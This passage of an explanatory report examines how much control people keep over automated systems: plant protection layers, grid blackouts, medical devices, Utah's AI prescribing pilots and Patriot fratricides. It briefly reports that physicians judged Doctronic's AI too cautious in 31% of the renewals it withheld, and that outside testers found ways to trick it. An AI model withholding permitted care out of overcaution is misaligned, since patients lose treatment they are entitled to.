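Engineers include the operator in the same kind of calculation, and commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm and enough time will fail to respond correctly one time in ten. If routine control fails dangerously once in ten years, and the valve above is the last defence, an accident should happen about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. The one-in-ten figure is a convention, and nobody has measured it for the particular operator and alarm. The calculation also assumes that the layers are independent,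 which they were not at Buncefield.

Staff sometimes need to bypass these systems. A technician cannot test a sensor safely if every test shuts down the plant, and a low-flow trip would prevent a pump from starting. IEC 61511 calls for controls on bypasses, such as keys or passwords. In a well-run plant, a bypass also needs written authorisation, a time limit and substitute protection while it is in place. These rules deliberately restrict the operator's override, because a bypass removes a layer of protection meant to work when the operator is wrong.

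Production problems can still lead people to use bypasses routinely. At a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008, operators bypassed safety interlocks during start-up to get around a long-standing heater problem. A vessel overheated and exploded, killing two workers.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

The assumption that an operator will respond to nine alarms out of ten makes little sense when hundreds arrive together, as they did at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning. Over the next five hours or so, liquid built up in a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

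In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guideline, classes up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. Even if each alarm took only five seconds to read and acknowledge, two people sharing the work equally would have needed about 11 and a half minutes, leaving no time to fix anything.

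*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The operators had hours to shut it down, and the authority and means to do so, but no clear picture of where the liquid was going. The lessons in a summary by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, include a cap on the number of alarms and a critical high-level alarm on the flare drum that promptly starts removing liquid.

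### Protection relays and automatic load shedding

Most emergency decisions on a grid must be made before an operator could respond to an alarm. A short circuit on a transmission line can damage equipment and destabilise generators within a fraction of a second. Protection relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second.

One common kind of protective relay, the distance relay, divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio suggests a fault, and its value indicates how far away the fault is. The relay trips at once for a nearby fault. For a more distant one it waits, often for up to a second or more, to let closer relays act first. However, a heavily loaded line with low voltage can look like a line with a distant fault.

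When demand for electricity exceeds generation, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (Hz), or 60 Hz in North America. Power stations raise their output within seconds, but if the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically disconnect groups of customers, which is called load shedding. Spain's system first disconnects the pumps that refill hydroelectric reservoirs, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz, and starts disconnecting industrial and other customers at 49 Hz. Engineers choose these thresholds and customers long in advance, and nobody approves the disconnection when it happens.

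Operators make the slower decisions, such as calling on power stations, switching lines and, if necessary, ordering power cuts. They have minutes or hours to decide, provided they know there is a problem.

### The North American blackout of 2003

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working and gave no sign that it had failed, so the operators did not know, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected without setting off an alarm. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned about problems, but FirstEnergy's staff gave these calls too little weight because their own system showed nothing unusual. Technicians restarted the failed computers at 15:08 but did not check with the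 control room that the alarms were working again.

At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star. The line was overloaded and its voltage was low, so the relay responded as it would to a short circuit, although there was none. Other lines and power stations then tripped across the region, and the cascade was over in about seven minutes. It cut off power to 50 million people in eight states and Canada, The Register (2004) reported.

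The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour after the first of the three lines failed, and they could disconnect customers, but they lacked the information they needed to recognize that they should.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming trees, and does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The alarm failure explains why the operators did nothing, but NERC argues that the company could have prevented the conditions that led to it. Operators who depend on alarms need a way to know when the alarms have stopped working.

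### The Iberian blackout of 2025

In Spain, the operators knew about the problem, high voltage, half an hour beforehand and acted, but the final collapse was too fast for them. Lightly loaded transmission lines raise the voltage, which generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower by absorbing reactive power.

The table draws on *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the account of the grid operator Red Eléctrica, and *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

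| Time on 28 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage begin to swing back and forth. Operators cut exports to France, connect more lines and disconnect shunt reactors because voltage is low |
| 12:19 | A second large swing begins. Operators cut exports further |
| 12:22 | The swings die down and voltage rises. Operators start reconnecting reactors and ask for more power stations |
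| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins its final rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapses |

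The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. Automatic load shedding, which engineers had built for a shortage of power, then worked as designed, but disconnecting customers raised the voltage further.

At 12:32, about 42% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was still in reserve and could have helped, but staff had to switch the reactors manually and did not have enough time. More power stations would also have helped, but the quickest one needed about 90 minutes to start. It had begun warming up only minutes before the collapse, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

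The operators' earlier actions had helped to create the danger. Cutting exports and connecting lines calmed the swings, but also reduced the load on each line and so raised the voltage. Operators also later needed some of the disconnected reactors. These actions were reasonable responses to the problem they faced at the time, and the first two followed an agreed procedure. Operators also couldn't monitor small installations such as rooftop solar panels, from which Red Eléctrica estimates the grid lost nearly 700 MW at around 12:22.

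Accounts differ on how far the operators should have foreseen the collapse. Red Eléctrica maintains that nobody could have predicted it at noon, and blames power stations that absorbed too little reactive power or disconnected too early. An energy policy research group at Cambridge wrote in its slides that the rise in voltage "was NOT unexpected" (EPRG, 2026). Both can be true, since the measures against the swings came after noon. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the power stations, but the ENTSO-E panel also found that many of the stations' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. The Spanish government faulted both the grid operator and the power stations.

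Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically. That is sensible, because even well-trained people could not have switched them in time. It would also take one more emergency decision out of operators' control, so the settings would need the checking that those at many power stations evidently lacked.

People still had to restart the grid. They used hydroelectric stations to create small working areas, added power stations and customers gradually, and then joined the areas together. Several attempts failed. CSN attributes some of the difficulty to procedures that were written for a local loss of power, not a nationwide one. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 4 a.m. the next day.

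### What AI does in control rooms

These protection systems mostly follow fixed rules. Control rooms use machine-learning systems mainly for predictions and advice. Grid operators use them to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Power stations and chemical plants use them to learn how a pump or turbine normally behaves and flag readings that suggest a fault. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, staff have used a generative AI tool since 2024 to search technical documents. None of these tools operates the equipment, but an inaccurate forecast may still lead an operator to make a bad decision.

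Chemical plants have gone further. In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa let a learned system control a distillation column for 35 days at a plant now owned by ENEOS Materials. The system adjusted valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. ENEOS Materials adopted it for regular use in 2023, and Saudi Aramco has since deployed the same method at a gas plant. This is closed-loop control with the operator on the loop, but it covers only routine control. A separate protection system can still shut the process down if the learned system makes a mistake. For protection systems, the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

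Research is ahead of practice. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of AI that explains past errors, predicts new ones or recommends what to do. It describes recommending actions in real time as a relatively new field. It is favourable about what these methods could do, but this is not evidence that control rooms use them.

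The nuclear industry is the most conservative about automation. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) states that advanced automation, in which a computer controls hazardous processes alone or shares control with a person, "is yet to be seen". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out four levels of AI autonomy in its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. At the first two, AI assists or augments a person's decisions. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. The NRC expects to examine systems more closely the more autonomous and important for safety they are. The plan neither approves nor bans any particular use.

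Staffing rules are a more immediate limit. The NRC's rules for conventional reactors require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The NRC has already accepted smaller crews for some new designs, including NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. In 2024, it proposed rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, that would ease operator licensing at plants whose safety does not depend on human action. Someone would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

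Some developers want more automation. Westinghouse is designing eVinci, a five-megawatt reactor with no operating record yet, to run largely by itself in places such as mines and remote communities while people monitor it from elsewhere.

Mascherona and colleagues argue that such plans depend above all on whether control can pass safely between person and machine. They cite an incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, when staff did not complete a switch from automatic to manual control of the rods and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. They list ways a handover could go wrong. For example, the machine might signal too late that it needs help, or the operator might take over before understanding the state of the plant. A machine meant to take control from an incapacitated operator could also act too late. The list is useful for designers, but the researchers derived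 it by reasoning about a generic plant and do not estimate how often these failures would occur.

If a reactor can shut down and cool itself for days without help, losing its communications link would not immediately endanger anyone. Remote supervision is therefore much easier to justify for such a reactor than for one that needs an operator within half an hour.

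## Which decisions do machines take in medicine?

Some medical machines treat patients without a person approving each treatment, while others only decide how closely a doctor will look at a case. Implanted defibrillators are the most independent because nobody could respond in time, which is also why power stations have automatic protection.

### Implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart. It treats dangerously fast rhythms that can stop the heart from pumping blood. A patient may lose consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without a shock.

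1. It measures the time between heartbeats and detects when the heart rate stays above a limit that a doctor has set, such as 200 beats a minute.
2. It checks the pattern of the signal, because exercise and less dangerous rhythms can also raise the heart rate.
3. It often tries a burst of small, usually painless pulses first.
4. If these fail, it charges for several seconds, confirms that the rhythm is still abnormal and gives a shock.

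An implantable defibrillator shocks the heart without human approval. Doctors choose its settings in advance and read its records afterwards. Holding a magnet over most models suspends the shocks, which helps hospital staff when a device delivers them by mistake but is little use to a patient who has collapsed.

In a 2005 trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, defibrillators reduced deaths by 23%. MADIT-RIT, a 2012 trial of 1,500 patients, showed that the settings matter a great deal. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients with conventional settings received treatment they did not need, and 6.6% died. When the device was set to treat only heart rates of 200 or more, 4% received unnecessary treatment and 3.2% died. People therefore still make an important decision when they choose the settings, months or years before an emergency.

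### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. Control-IQ, a widely used example made by Tandem, repeats this loop every five minutes:

1. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind the blood by several minutes.
2. Software in the pump forecasts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead.
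3. If the forecast is below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the pump stops its background flow of insulin. If it is above 160, the pump increases the flow.
4. If the forecast is above 180, the pump can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour.

The software limits each extra dose to 60% of what it calculates the person needs to reach 110 mg/dL:

extra dose = 0.6 × (G − 110) / S

Here *G* is the forecast and *S* is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. With a forecast of 210 and an *S* of 50, the pump gives 0.6 × 100 / 50 = 1.2 units, minus an allowance for insulin still active from earlier doses.

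The operator is the patient, who is on the loop. Patients enter the carbohydrate in each meal and approve the dose for it. They can cancel a dose in progress, give themselves more, set a different target for exercise or turn the automation off. But they can't remove insulin that has already entered the body, where it keeps working for several hours. If they have had too much, they must eat sugar. They also sleep for about a third of the day, so they depend on alarms to wake them.

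In a six-month trial published in 2019, 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 used a sensor and pump without it. The Control-IQ group's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 2.6 hours a day. Nobody had severely low glucose. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, because the tubing that delivers insulin failed.

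### Eye screening without a clinician

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. The disease damages the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the machine-learning software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

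The pivotal trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert readers who had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It produced a result for 96% of patients.

If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, software with these rates finds 174 of them, misses 26, and wrongly refers 74 healthy people. A specialist will soon correct the unnecessary referrals. The 26 missed patients go home believing they are healthy, and no clinician has looked at their photographs. Their doctor can still refer them, but has little reason to unless they report symptoms.

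### Which mammograms get a second reader

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software therefore decided whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram, although at least one radiologist still read each of them. It also gave radiologists decision support as they read.

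*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The full results, the last of which appeared in January 2026, are stronger.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
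| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are found between one screening and the next, so they include cancers that radiologists missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers with AI, which was not statistically significant. The trial showed that AI did not make interval cancers appreciably more common, which was its purpose. AI also cut radiologists' reading by 44%.

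This is the best evidence for any learned system in this section, but it concerns one version of the software in one country. When researchers applied two versions to past Norwegian scans, the older one, used in MASAI, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. With the older version, about one in eight of these cancers would have had only one reader. A software update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital's rules stay the same. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

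Hospitals can also use AI only as an extra check. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, and the software could send a scan to a joint review even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this combination was better than conventional reading. The combination keeps both human readers but gives up most of the saving in work.

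### AI that prescribes

Utah has gone further than other US states in letting AI prescribe. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the state had waived its legal requirements for a pilot programme and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Doctronic, which runs the pilot, signed its agreement with the state in October 2025. The agreement, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists 192 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The system checks this against Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then renews the prescription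 for up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

Two companies joined in October 2026 with similar plans to reduce human review in stages. August AI renews prescriptions, while Nolla Health also issues first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels, based on photographs of the patient's face. The table draws on the Doctronic agreement and, for the newer pilots, on Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

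| Pilot | Before the prescription goes out | Next stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | A physician approves every renewal | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for 1,000 patients | Physicians review 5–10% each month |
| August AI | Clinicians approve the first 250 renewals | Clinicians review the next 1,000 afterwards | Clinicians check at least 5% in each class of drug |
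| Nolla Health | Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | Physicians review prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly | Physicians check at least 10% each month |

No company can move to the next stage without the state's approval. Nolla must also reach 95% agreement with its reviewing physicians and miss no case that its rules should have stopped, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state has tightened Doctronic's terms since the launch. Physicians must now approve 250 renewals in each group of drugs, up from 250 in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

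Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah was still in its first stage seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the rest, at least one physician had agreed with 97% of them overall. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it did not renew.

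These figures are encouraging, but Doctronic's own physicians supplied them. The 97% also favours the AI, because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so nobody rechecked cases where the first had wrongly agreed with the AI. Experiments have found that wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians, so the advice itself may have caused some of the agreement. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. An early update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents in about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit to trick the system.

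In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) stressed that a physician reviewed every renewal. That review answers the objection only for the first stage. Later, a physician's name will still appear on each prescription, but that physician may not have seen the case. Patients could then hold the physician responsible for an error that he or she may have had no chance to prevent. The pharmacist will be the last professional who can question a renewal before the patient takes the drug, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

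Checking a sample often misses rare errors. Suppose that one prescription renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and physicians review a random 5%. About ten of every 10,000 renewals would be dangerous, and there would be a 60% chance that the sample included none of them. Sampling can reveal a general decline in quality, but individual patients need other protection, such as fixed rules that block dangerous combinations of drugs.

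*The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes how some other states restrict medical chatbots and how Pennsylvania's medical board took legal action over one in May. But people can already get health advice from AI without a clinician. Doctronic's free chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations before the Utah pilot, and its users see a physician only if they choose to pay for a video visit. Nobody has to check what people do with a chatbot's advice, whereas a prescription has to go through a pharmacist.

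### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died as a result. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, it could kill the patient. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the manufacturer relied on software instead for the Therac-25.

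In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. Part of the software missed the correction, and the strong beam hit the patient directly. The machine stopped and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed, along with "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless malfunctions, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The video monitor was off and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient, who died five months later.

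The operator had the authority to stop and as much time as she wanted, but the display showed her false information. More training in how to override the machine would not have helped much, but a separate interlock would have. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, and its hardware protection prevented overdoses. Chemical plants keep their protection systems separate from routine controls for the same reason.

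### How medicine differs from a cockpit

Most medical decisions are slower than those in a cockpit. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again and a physician can telephone a patient before renewing a drug, so clinicians usually have time to override the machine. But a hospital can take that time away by giving each clinician more cases, and the savings that make AI attractive come partly from doing so. Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise, as research on colonoscopy suggests.

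An aircraft's crew is clearly responsible for the flight, but a patient's care may involve a family doctor, a specialist, a pharmacist, a software company and the patient, each of whom has only some of the information. Doctronic, for instance, can check a patient's prescriptions but may not see the family doctor's notes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether prescription renewals should require access to the patient's health record. When more people are involved in a patient's care, more of them can catch an error, but each may assume that someone else has checked.

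Errors in medicine are also harder to discover. Investigators examine every airliner crash, whereas a stroke after a wrongly renewed prescription may look like the natural course of the disease. In the MASAI trial, researchers had to follow women until their next screening, about two years later, to count the cancers the first screening had missed. A clinic that uses AI without such follow-up could miss cases for years without its staff noticing.

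## What control is left when a machine acts faster than a person can?

When a machine must act within seconds, nobody can approve each action, but people can decide beforehand where, when and for how long it may act, what it may act against, and who can switch it off. Doctors do this when they set the heart rate at which an implanted defibrillator treats a patient. Armed forces set such limits on air defences, and a badly chosen limit can kill people on their own side.

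Many warships carry Phalanx, an automatic gun, as their last defence against missiles. Its radar finds fast objects approaching the ship, and its computer determines whether each is a threat, aims the gun and fires up to 75 rounds a second. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds. In automatic mode, Phalanx therefore fires without an operator's permission, which it needs in manual mode. The crew choose the mode and the directions in which the gun may fire, and can order it to hold fire.

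These limits can fail when something unexpected falls within them. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic fibres that confuses radar, as an Iraqi missile approached. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, also has two modes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

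Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it must tell missiles from friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it could not reliably handle ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to take part in each step. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode more than it should have after the Gulf War.

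### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent.

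The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have sent back a coded reply, but got none. The system had most likely lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

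The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery and knew little about the surrounding air traffic.

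*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a much shorter time of less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British figure is more credible because the inquiry had the wreckage, the flight data and statements from American witnesses. It also makes the case more troubling, because it means the people who approved the shot had some time to wait.

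The inquiry blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's isolation, problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) on both sides, and the planning of flight routes. Most of these were limits that people had set badly before the Tornado took off. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

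### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, one of two, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

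The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each grew more confident because the others agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Neither account gives the number of seconds the crews had.

The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. If Hawley's version of the launch is right, the new safeguard failed because making a launcher ready also gave it permission to fire.

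### What the Patriot investigations blamed

Patriot did well at the job it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

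With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier would make dangerous mistakes. A system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms, so almost a third of its 13 warnings would be for friendly aircraft. In practice, 18% of engagements were friendly fire, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

The Board blamed the shootdowns on IFF equipment that had already performed badly in exercises, poor data sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdowns to earlier flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

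The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. Iraq launched no more missiles that would have tested the rule. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests.

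### AI that proposes targets

Some newer AI systems suggest targets and leave the decision to strike to a person. But if the software produces targets quickly enough, that person may have no more time to consider each one than a Patriot missile crew has.

The best-known examples are two Israeli systems, the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly rates how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, and that analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

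The claims about Lavender are disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

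If the reported figures were right, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, the review would take around three working years. The military has not released records showing how long its analysts took.

The public figures for the United States describe a goal rather than actual practice. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using the Maven targeting software aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. She also reported that about 20 people could do work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

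Monitoring is also inconsistent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including ones that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage.

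### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Its main requirements are:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
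- The weapon must keep to limits of time and place that match their intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and operators must be able to understand its controls and switch it off.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.
- A semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications must not pick new targets by itself.

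Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or saturation attacks do not need the senior review. Phalanx and Patriot fit this exemption. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon has declined to say which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is.

The definitions also leave gaps. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can act alone count as semi-autonomous only because policy keeps an operator involved. Software that only proposes targets may fall outside the definitions altogether. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system.

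On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

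### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed who should set the limits on military use of AI. In January, the Pentagon decided that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response "unprecedented coercive actions". Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and by April one court had temporarily blocked the measures while another had let a related designation stand for the time being.

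Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though it did not oppose such weapons in principle. The Pentagon said it had no plans for the disputed uses, but that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use their tools. A supplier may well know best where its model fails, but a contract is a weak way to limit weapons because the public may never see it and the next supplier may accept different terms.

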